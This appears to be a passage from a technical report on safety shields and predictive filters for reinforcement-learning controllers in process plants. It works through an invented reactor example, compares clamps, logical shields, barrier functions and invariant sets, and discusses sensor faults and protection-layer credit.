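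### Ordinary step tests carry risk too

Defenders of automatic exploration can reply that engineers already run tests that disturb working plants, and that nobody expects those tests to be free of risk. It would therefore be fairer to compare a learning controller with the tests it replaces. An algorithm that takes smaller steps near a limit may be safer than an engineer working to a fixed test plan and a deadline.

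That argument works for a single experiment, but it is weaker for a controller that never stops experimenting. If each manual step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an upset, a plant that runs 30 steps every three years would average 0.01 upsets a year. A controller whose probes are ten times safer, but which makes ten a day, would cause an average of 0.37 a year, about 37 times as many.

The controller could make only about 100 of these probes a year without causing more upsets, on average, than the manual tests. A plant could fit that many into a few supervised sessions. With so few probes, methods that choose informative ones would matter more than methods that allow many.

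## Can a separate check stop unsafe actions while the controller learns?

Even a controller that rarely experiments can propose a dangerous action, either as a probe or because of a bad update. A shield is a separate program that checks each proposed action before it reaches the plant and blocks or corrects it if necessary. In principle, the policy can then change freely because the protection doesn't depend on it, though the shield is limited by the information it has about the plant.

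The examples in this section use a simple model of the invented reactor on a day with warm feed. From one minute to the next,

Tₜ₊₁ = Tₜ + 0.5 − 0.1·(uₜ − 50),

where T is the temperature in °C and u is the opening of the cooling valve in percent. The reactor warms by 0.5 °C a minute with the valve at 50% and holds steady at 55%. It is now at 94 °C, the limit is 95 °C, and the policy proposes an opening of 42%. That would take the reactor to 95.3 °C.

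### Clamps and rate limits

The simplest check is a clamp, which keeps a setting within a fixed range, such as the 20% to 90% already set for the cooling valve. It is usually combined with a rate limit, which restricts how fast the setting can change. Engineers need to know only the allowed range and speed, and they can test both limits in minutes.

A clamp applies the same limits at 94 °C as at 85 °C, so it allows the 42% valve opening. To prevent any rise past 95 °C that day, engineers would have to set the clamp to keep the valve at least 55% open at all times. The temperature could then never rise, even when the reactor was too cold.

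### Shields that look up the permitted actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposed a check, called a shield, that depends on the state of the plant. Engineers write the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "the temperature never exceeds 95 °C". They also supply an abstraction, a simplified model with a finite number of states that lists which states can follow each action. A program uses the requirement and the abstraction to work out in advance which actions in each state could lead to a violation that no later action can prevent. While the plant runs, the shield only has to look up which actions are unsafe in the current state.

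Suppose the abstraction divides the reactor's temperature into bands of 1 °C. In the band from 93 to 94 °C, the shield has to allow for the hottest case, so it permits only valve openings of 45% or more. Between 94 and 95 °C, it requires at least 55%. Narrower bands would make the shield less restrictive but enlarge the table. With 100 bands each for temperature, drum level, cooling-water temperature and valve position, the table would have 100 million states.

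Alshiekh and colleagues found that shielded programs performed at least as well as unshielded ones in their tests, and most learned better. They say the method's main drawback is that it needs an approximate model of when each action is unsafe.

Later versions allow a small risk instead of none. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the risk of every action in every state and hides actions whose risk is above a threshold, such as 1% or 0.1%. In a simulated grid with pools of lava, the shielded programs had only a few accidents. An unshielded program reached a reasonable score but kept having accidents throughout training, so an owner could not have judged its safety from its score.

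### Computing the smallest correction

A safety filter computes a correction instead of looking up a list. Wabersich and Zeilinger proposed the predictive version in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018). If the policy proposes an action u, the filter plans a sequence of actions v₀, v₁, … that solves

minimise (v₀ − u)²
subject to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, vₖ) at every step,
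every xₖ and vₖ within its limits,
and the last state x_N in a set already known to be safe.

Here f is the filter's model of the plant. The filter applies v₀, discards the rest of the plan and solves the problem again at the next step. If the proposed action u fits into a safe plan, v₀ equals u and the filter leaves the action unchanged.

With a plan one step long and no terminal set, the reactor example needs only arithmetic. The next temperature must satisfy

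94 + 0.5 − 0.1·(v − 50) ≤ 95,

which gives v ≥ 45. The filter raises the opening from 42% to 45%, and the model predicts exactly 95 °C.

That correction relies on the estimate of 0.5 °C for the heat gain. If the true gain is 0.9 °C, the corrected action takes the reactor to 95.4 °C. Engineers can allow for this error by adding a margin of 0.4 °C, so the filter targets 94.6 °C and raises the opening to 49%. The reactor then stays within the limit in both cases, but the filter overrides the policy more often and makes larger corrections.

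With two inputs, the "smallest" correction depends on how engineers weigh them. Suppose 0.1 m³/h of extra feed warms the reactor by 0.05 °C a minute, and engineers give that feed change the same weight as one point of valve opening. To remove the 0.3 °C excess, the filter opens the valve by 2.4 points and cuts the feed by 0.12 m³/h. The filter has an advantage over separate clamps on each valve because it accounts for the combined effect of feed and cooling. The weights belong in the hazard study because they determine whether a correction reduces production or uses water.

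### Why checking one step ahead can fail

The calculation assumed that the valve could reach any position within a minute. Suppose instead that it moves at most 2 points a minute and is now 45% open, with the reactor at 92 °C and warming by 1 °C a minute. A one-step check lets the policy hold the valve there for three minutes, because the predicted temperatures of 93, 94 and 95 °C are within the limit. At 95 °C the valve needs to be 55% open, but it can only reach 47% in the next minute. Even if the valve opens as fast as possible from then on, the reactor peaks at 97 °C.

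The filter has to detect earlier that the safety margin is running out. For each valve position, engineers can calculate the highest temperature at which opening the valve at full speed will still keep the reactor at or below 95 °C.

| Present valve opening | Highest recoverable temperature |
|---|---|
| 35% | 86.0 °C |
| 45% | 93.0 °C |
| 49% | 94.4 °C |
| 53% | 95.0 °C |

The combinations of temperature and valve position at or below these limits form a control invariant set. *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (Bo, Agyeman and colleagues, 2023) defines a set R as control invariant if for every state x in R some permitted action u leads to a next state that is also in R. A robust version requires this to hold for every disturbance within stated bounds. If the filter permits only actions that keep the reactor in the set, it starts opening the valve at 93 °C, two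 minutes before the one-step check would, and the temperature levels off at exactly 95 °C.

A long enough lookahead can have the same effect. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) tested several simulated tasks, varying how many steps ahead their shield looked. In one task, the program chose between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk at each of 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the final policy took the risky road and 40.1% of its runs were unsafe, while with 100 steps or more, no runs were unsafe. In another task, extending the lookahead from 6 steps to 200 reduced unsafe runs from 47.1% to 1.5%, but also cut the reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

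A control barrier function expresses a similar idea as a single number h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter requires

h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − α)·h(xₖ), with α between 0 and 1.

If h is the distance to 95 °C and α is 0.5, the reactor may use at most half its remaining margin each minute. At 94 °C it may warm to at most 94.5 °C, which requires a valve opening of 50%. The slow valve could not get from 45% to 50% in a minute, so this h would not be a valid barrier function for it. Defining h as the distance to the limits in the table above would work, because opening the valve at full speed never reduces that distance.

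The table below compares what the designs need to know. The last column assumes that the valve can reach the stated opening in time.

| Design | What engineers must supply | Smallest opening allowed at 94 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Clamp and rate limit | Valve range and speed | 20% |
| Logical shield, 1 °C bands | Finite model of the plant and a formal safety requirement | 55% |
| Predictive filter, one step, no margin | Plant model and limits | 45% |
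| Barrier function, α = 0.5 | Plant model and a valid function h | 50% |
| Invariant set, valve moving 2 points a minute | Plant model, disturbance bounds and the set | 49.7% |

Finding the set is the hard part. Here it took a few lines of arithmetic because the model is linear and has only two variables. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* that the usual method for general nonlinear systems needs exponentially more computation as the number of variables grows.

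Engineers can avoid computing the largest possible set by using a backup controller, as Hans and colleagues did for their simulated gas turbine. The filter permits an action only if the backup could then bring the plant into a small set known to be safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three filters of this kind. This approach is attractive for a plant that already has a well-tuned PID controller, although engineers would still have to establish where that controller is safe.

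### A supervisor that retrains the policy

Bo and colleagues tested an invariant-set supervisor on a simulated stirred reactor with a cooling jacket. The controller set the coolant temperature and had to keep the reactor between 345 and 355 K. They first calculated the largest control invariant set, which covered the whole permitted temperature range but only part of the concentration range, because with too much or too little unreacted material no coolant temperature could keep the reactor within its limits for long.

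Every training run started inside the set, and any action that led out of it was penalised. Twenty policies trained this way left the set in an average of 8.42% of test runs, compared with 34.30% for training without the set. The individual policies ranged from 0.02% to 13.90%, although they differed only in the random element of their training.

For use on the plant, Bo and colleagues added a "Safety Supervisor", which predicts the next state from the proposed action and a model of the reactor. If the predicted state is inside the set, the action goes ahead. If it is outside, the supervisor penalises the action, updates the policy and uses it to generate another. It repeats this until the policy produces a safe action. If it reaches a maximum number of updates first, it takes a safe action from a stored backup table.

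With the supervisor, all 10,000 simulated runs stayed inside the set. When tested without the supervisor, the policy left the set in 7.91% of runs before this online stage and in 0.02% afterwards.

On a real plant, this safeguard would itself make unreviewed changes to the policy. It updates the policy during operation, when the reactor is near the edge of the set, and within seconds the new parameters affect the policy's actions in other states too. The rejected actions never reach the reactor, which is an advantage over exploring on the plant. But the policy learns from the model's predictions of what those actions would have done, so it also learns the model's errors.

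The protection can work without the retraining. The proof that the reactor stays in the set assumes unlimited updates, but with disturbances included, Bo and colleagues had time for only two in each six-second control interval. After that, the backup table has to provide the safe action. They note that engineers can set the maximum number of updates to zero and rely on the table alone, with some loss of performance. An owner who wants a frozen policy could do that and store the rejected actions for retraining before the next release.

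The supervisor also relies on known limits on the size of disturbances. When the inlet concentration and temperature varied, the supervisor checked each action against the worst disturbance within fixed bounds, and again all 10,000 runs stayed inside the set. Without that check, 28 runs left it. Each run lasted 20 minutes (200 six-second steps), so at the same rate a reactor operating continuously would leave the set about once every five days. The runs started from states throughout the set, so a reactor that spends most of its time near its setpoint might leave it less often.

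### What happens when the shield learns too

A shield with a cautious fixed model may block many safe actions, so several recent proposals let the shield learn about the plant too.

Goodall and Belardinelli's method requires engineers to supply a linear backup controller and a set of states in which that controller is safe. A Gaussian process learns how the system responds and predicts a region of likely states for each future step. The shield allows the learned policy to act only if, with the backup controller taking over afterwards, every predicted region stays within the limits and the last one lies inside the safe set.

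The tests used ten simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole and steering around obstacles. By the end of training, the shielded controller had no violations in any task. It had some early in training because the Gaussian process did not yet have enough data to estimate its own uncertainty. On a plant, that early period would be the first weeks of operation.

In the hardest task, a hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the robot stayed upright only because the backup controller ran it the whole time. The same could happen in a plant with a small safe set, and a report of "no violations" would then give no information about the learned policy. The report has to include the number of interventions as well.

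The guarantee also weakens with time, because the small risk permitted at each step adds up. With a permitted risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, the robot is guaranteed to stay safe over its 1,000 steps with a probability of only 90%. For a reactor controller that decides once a minute, with a permitted risk of 1 in 100,000 per decision, the guaranteed probability of safety would fall to zero after 69 days, although the true risk of a violation may be much lower than the guarantee allows.

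Brorholt and colleagues assume that engineers know which outcomes can follow each action but not how likely they are. As data arrive, their program estimates a range for each probability and recomputes the shield. If the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses 10% and allows it.

A robust shield can prevent the learning that would make it less cautious, because it treats untried actions the same as those known to be dangerous. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this by letting the program take a random action 5% of the time without a check by the shield. When they restricted random actions to those the shield allowed, the program tended to stop exploring once it had found one acceptable route. On the reactor, with one decision a minute, the 5% rate would mean about 72 unchecked random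 actions a day. No hazard study team could accept that, so a reactor would need either planned tests or a shield that starts with better information.

A cautious shield did not always produce safer policies, either. In a simulated aircraft task, the program found a mediocre route early and collected most of its data there. The shield then rated that route as safer than less familiar ones and kept the aircraft on it.

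Updating the shield more often did not reliably prevent unsafe runs. The table gives the share of unsafe runs under the final policy in two of the tasks.

| Shield update | Aircraft task | Gravity task |
|---|---|---|
| Every 250 training runs | 12.9% | 0.0% |
| Every 1,000 training runs | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| Every 2,000 training runs | 7.0% | 8.2% |

In three of the five tasks, updating the shield could also temporarily reduce the reward, because the policy had adapted to a different set of permitted actions. A plant owner should therefore treat a new version of the shield as carefully as a new policy, and test the shield and policy together.

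The statistical guarantees become harder to defend as well. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, prove a result about a set chosen in advance. If a program uses the same data to search for a set and to confirm that it is safe, it may pick one that looks safe only by chance. They say such repeated updates need a separate argument before anyone can certify the result. Some proposals learn the safety measure itself. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026), a trained function predicts whether the system will stay safe over a fixed horizon, and the filter relies on that prediction. Engineers then don't have to design a barrier function, but the check could be wrong in the same unfamiliar states as the policy.

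*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that engineers prove safe in advance for any values of certain unknown quantities within stated bounds. Only the bounds change during operation, and new data can make the shield more permissive but never stricter. In one example, the exact response of a train's brakes to commands is unknown. As measurements tighten the bounds on that response, the shield lets the train accelerate closer to its stopping point.

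That rule makes sense if the unknown quantity is constant, but many quantities in a process plant vary. Suppose the reactor's shield starts with an assumed heat gain of up to 0.9 °C a minute and requires an opening of 49% at 94 °C. After a quiet month, it lowers that bound to 0.5 °C and accepts 45%. If a more reactive batch of feed then arrives, the old error of 0.4 °C returns. In a second train example, the slope of the track varies, and the shield loosens its estimate of the slope as the train moves away from where it was measured. A reactor shield could likewise widen its bound on the heat gain as time passes, and reset it to the original value whenever the feed changes.

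### A policy that comes to rely on the filter

A shield also affects what the policy learns. If the policy proposes 42% and the filter applies 45%, the program must record 45%, just as it must record an operator's override. Even with accurate records, a problem remains. At 94 °C, the filter raises every proposal below 45% to 45%, so the result is the same and nothing in the data discourages the policy from proposing 42% or even 20%. As in offline learning, the critic's estimates for openings missing from the records are also guesses.

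*CBF-RL* (2025) tested a policy trained with a barrier-function filter in a simulated navigation task. The policy did well with the filter running and much worse without it. When the reward used in training also discouraged proposing unsafe actions, the policy could reach its goal without the filter.

The reactor's reward could similarly include a small penalty for each point of correction. If the penalty is too large, the policy will stay far from the limit to avoid corrections and give up production that the filter would have allowed. But some penalty seems worthwhile, because the filter will sometimes be out of service and can miss unsafe actions when it is running. If the policy alone would take the reactor past 95 °C ten times a day and the filter missed one case in 1,000, the reactor would still pass 95 °C three or four times a year.

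If frequent corrections keep reducing production, someone at the plant will probably suggest raising the filter's limit from 95 to 97 °C. That change should go through management of change like any other, even if it only involves editing one number.

### When no correction is good enough

Sometimes the filter's problem has no solution. Suppose a disturbance takes the reactor to 94.8 °C with the slow valve at 45%. The valve can reach at most 47% in the next minute, and the reactor would still reach 95.6 °C. No permitted action satisfies the limit, so an optimisation program returns an error instead of a valve position.

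When the filter fails, the result depends on fallback code that engineers may have written without much thought. If the software applies the policy's proposed action unchecked, it removes the protection when it is most needed. If it holds the last valve position, the reactor keeps warming by 1 °C a minute.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, note that small model errors can cause such failures. They add a second optimisation problem that permits violations but penalises them, so it always has a solution. In effect, the filter first finds the smallest violation it can achieve, then picks the action closest to the proposed one that keeps the violation that small. They prove that this brings the system back towards the states where the original filter works, and demonstrate it in numerical examples. On the reactor, this filter would open the valve at full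 speed, and the temperature would peak at 96.8 °C.

In the same situation, the shield of Brorholt and colleagues falls back to allowing only actions whose safety is within one percentage point of the best available. It spent most of its time in this fallback mode in the aircraft task, so an owner should count how often a shield uses its fallback as well as how often it intervenes.

Neither remedy helps once the reaction releases heat faster than a fully open valve can remove it. The filter should therefore raise an alarm whenever it finds no acceptable action, and a simple rule outside the filter could cut the feed. The trip at 105 °C must still work regardless of what the filter is doing.

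### One bad sensor for two programs

If a safety filter reads the same temperature sensor as the policy, one sensor error can make both fail. Suppose the sensor reads 2 °C low, so that a reactor at 94 °C appears to be at 92 °C. The filter predicts that an opening of 42% will bring the reactor to 93.3 °C and allows it, but the true temperature rises to 95.3 °C, above the 95 °C limit. While the error lasts, the filter holds the reactor to 97 °C instead of 95 °C.

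With a sensor stuck at 85 °C, the filter predicts 86.3 °C every minute and accepts 42% each time, while the real reactor heats from 85 to 105 °C in about 15 minutes. Every prediction differs from the next reading, so a filter that compared the two would detect the fault quickly, but many filters don't make this comparison.

The proofs do not usually cover such faults. Goodall and Belardinelli, for example, assume that sensor errors are random, Gaussian and of known size, which describes a healthy sensor. A second sensor for the shield would catch most single failures, as long as the two do not share a power supply, a pipe connection or a calibration error.

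### Does a shield count as a protection layer?

Alshiekh and colleagues describe their shield as independent of the details of the learning algorithm, which is valuable because engineers can analyse the shield without understanding the neural network. Process safety engineers use "independent" in a different sense. In a layer of protection analysis, they credit a layer only if it still works after the event that started the trouble and after the other layers have failed.

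A shield in the normal control system rarely meets that test. It usually runs on the same computer as the policy, reads the same sensors and moves the same valve. Suppose the unshielded controller would take the reactor to 105 °C four times a year, three times because of a bad decision and once because of a failed temperature sensor. A shield that stops 99% of the bad decisions but shares the sensor leaves 1.03 excursions a year. Even a perfect shield that shares the sensor would leave one, a reduction by a factor of four. A team that entered "99% effective" in its analysis would underestimate the frequency of excursions by a factor of about 25.

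Under IEC 61511, a protective function in the normal control system can be credited with reducing risk by at most a factor of ten, and it must be separate from whatever caused the event. When a learned controller is the cause and the shield shares equipment with it, it is safest to give the shield no credit.

To earn credit, the shield would need its own temperature sensor, its own computer, and a way to act without the cooling valve, such as closing the feed. The learning program must not be able to change the shield's limits or model. Technicians would have to test the shield at fixed intervals, as they do the trip, and engineers would need evidence of how often it fails when needed.

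These requirements favour simple designs. Engineers can check every entry in a short table that gives the maximum temperature for each valve position, and can test the table by feeding in false readings. It is much harder to show that an optimisation program with a nonlinear model will always find an answer within a minute, and harder still if the model keeps learning. A shield that met all the requirements would be very similar to an additional trip with a lower setting.

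An owner can use both kinds. A simple, separate interlock can provide the protection that the safety calculation relies on. A predictive filter in the control system makes fine corrections and should reduce how often the interlock has to trip, even if the filter receives no credit in the analysis beforehand. Once the plant has run for a few years, the recorded number of excursions will be lower by however many the filter has prevented.
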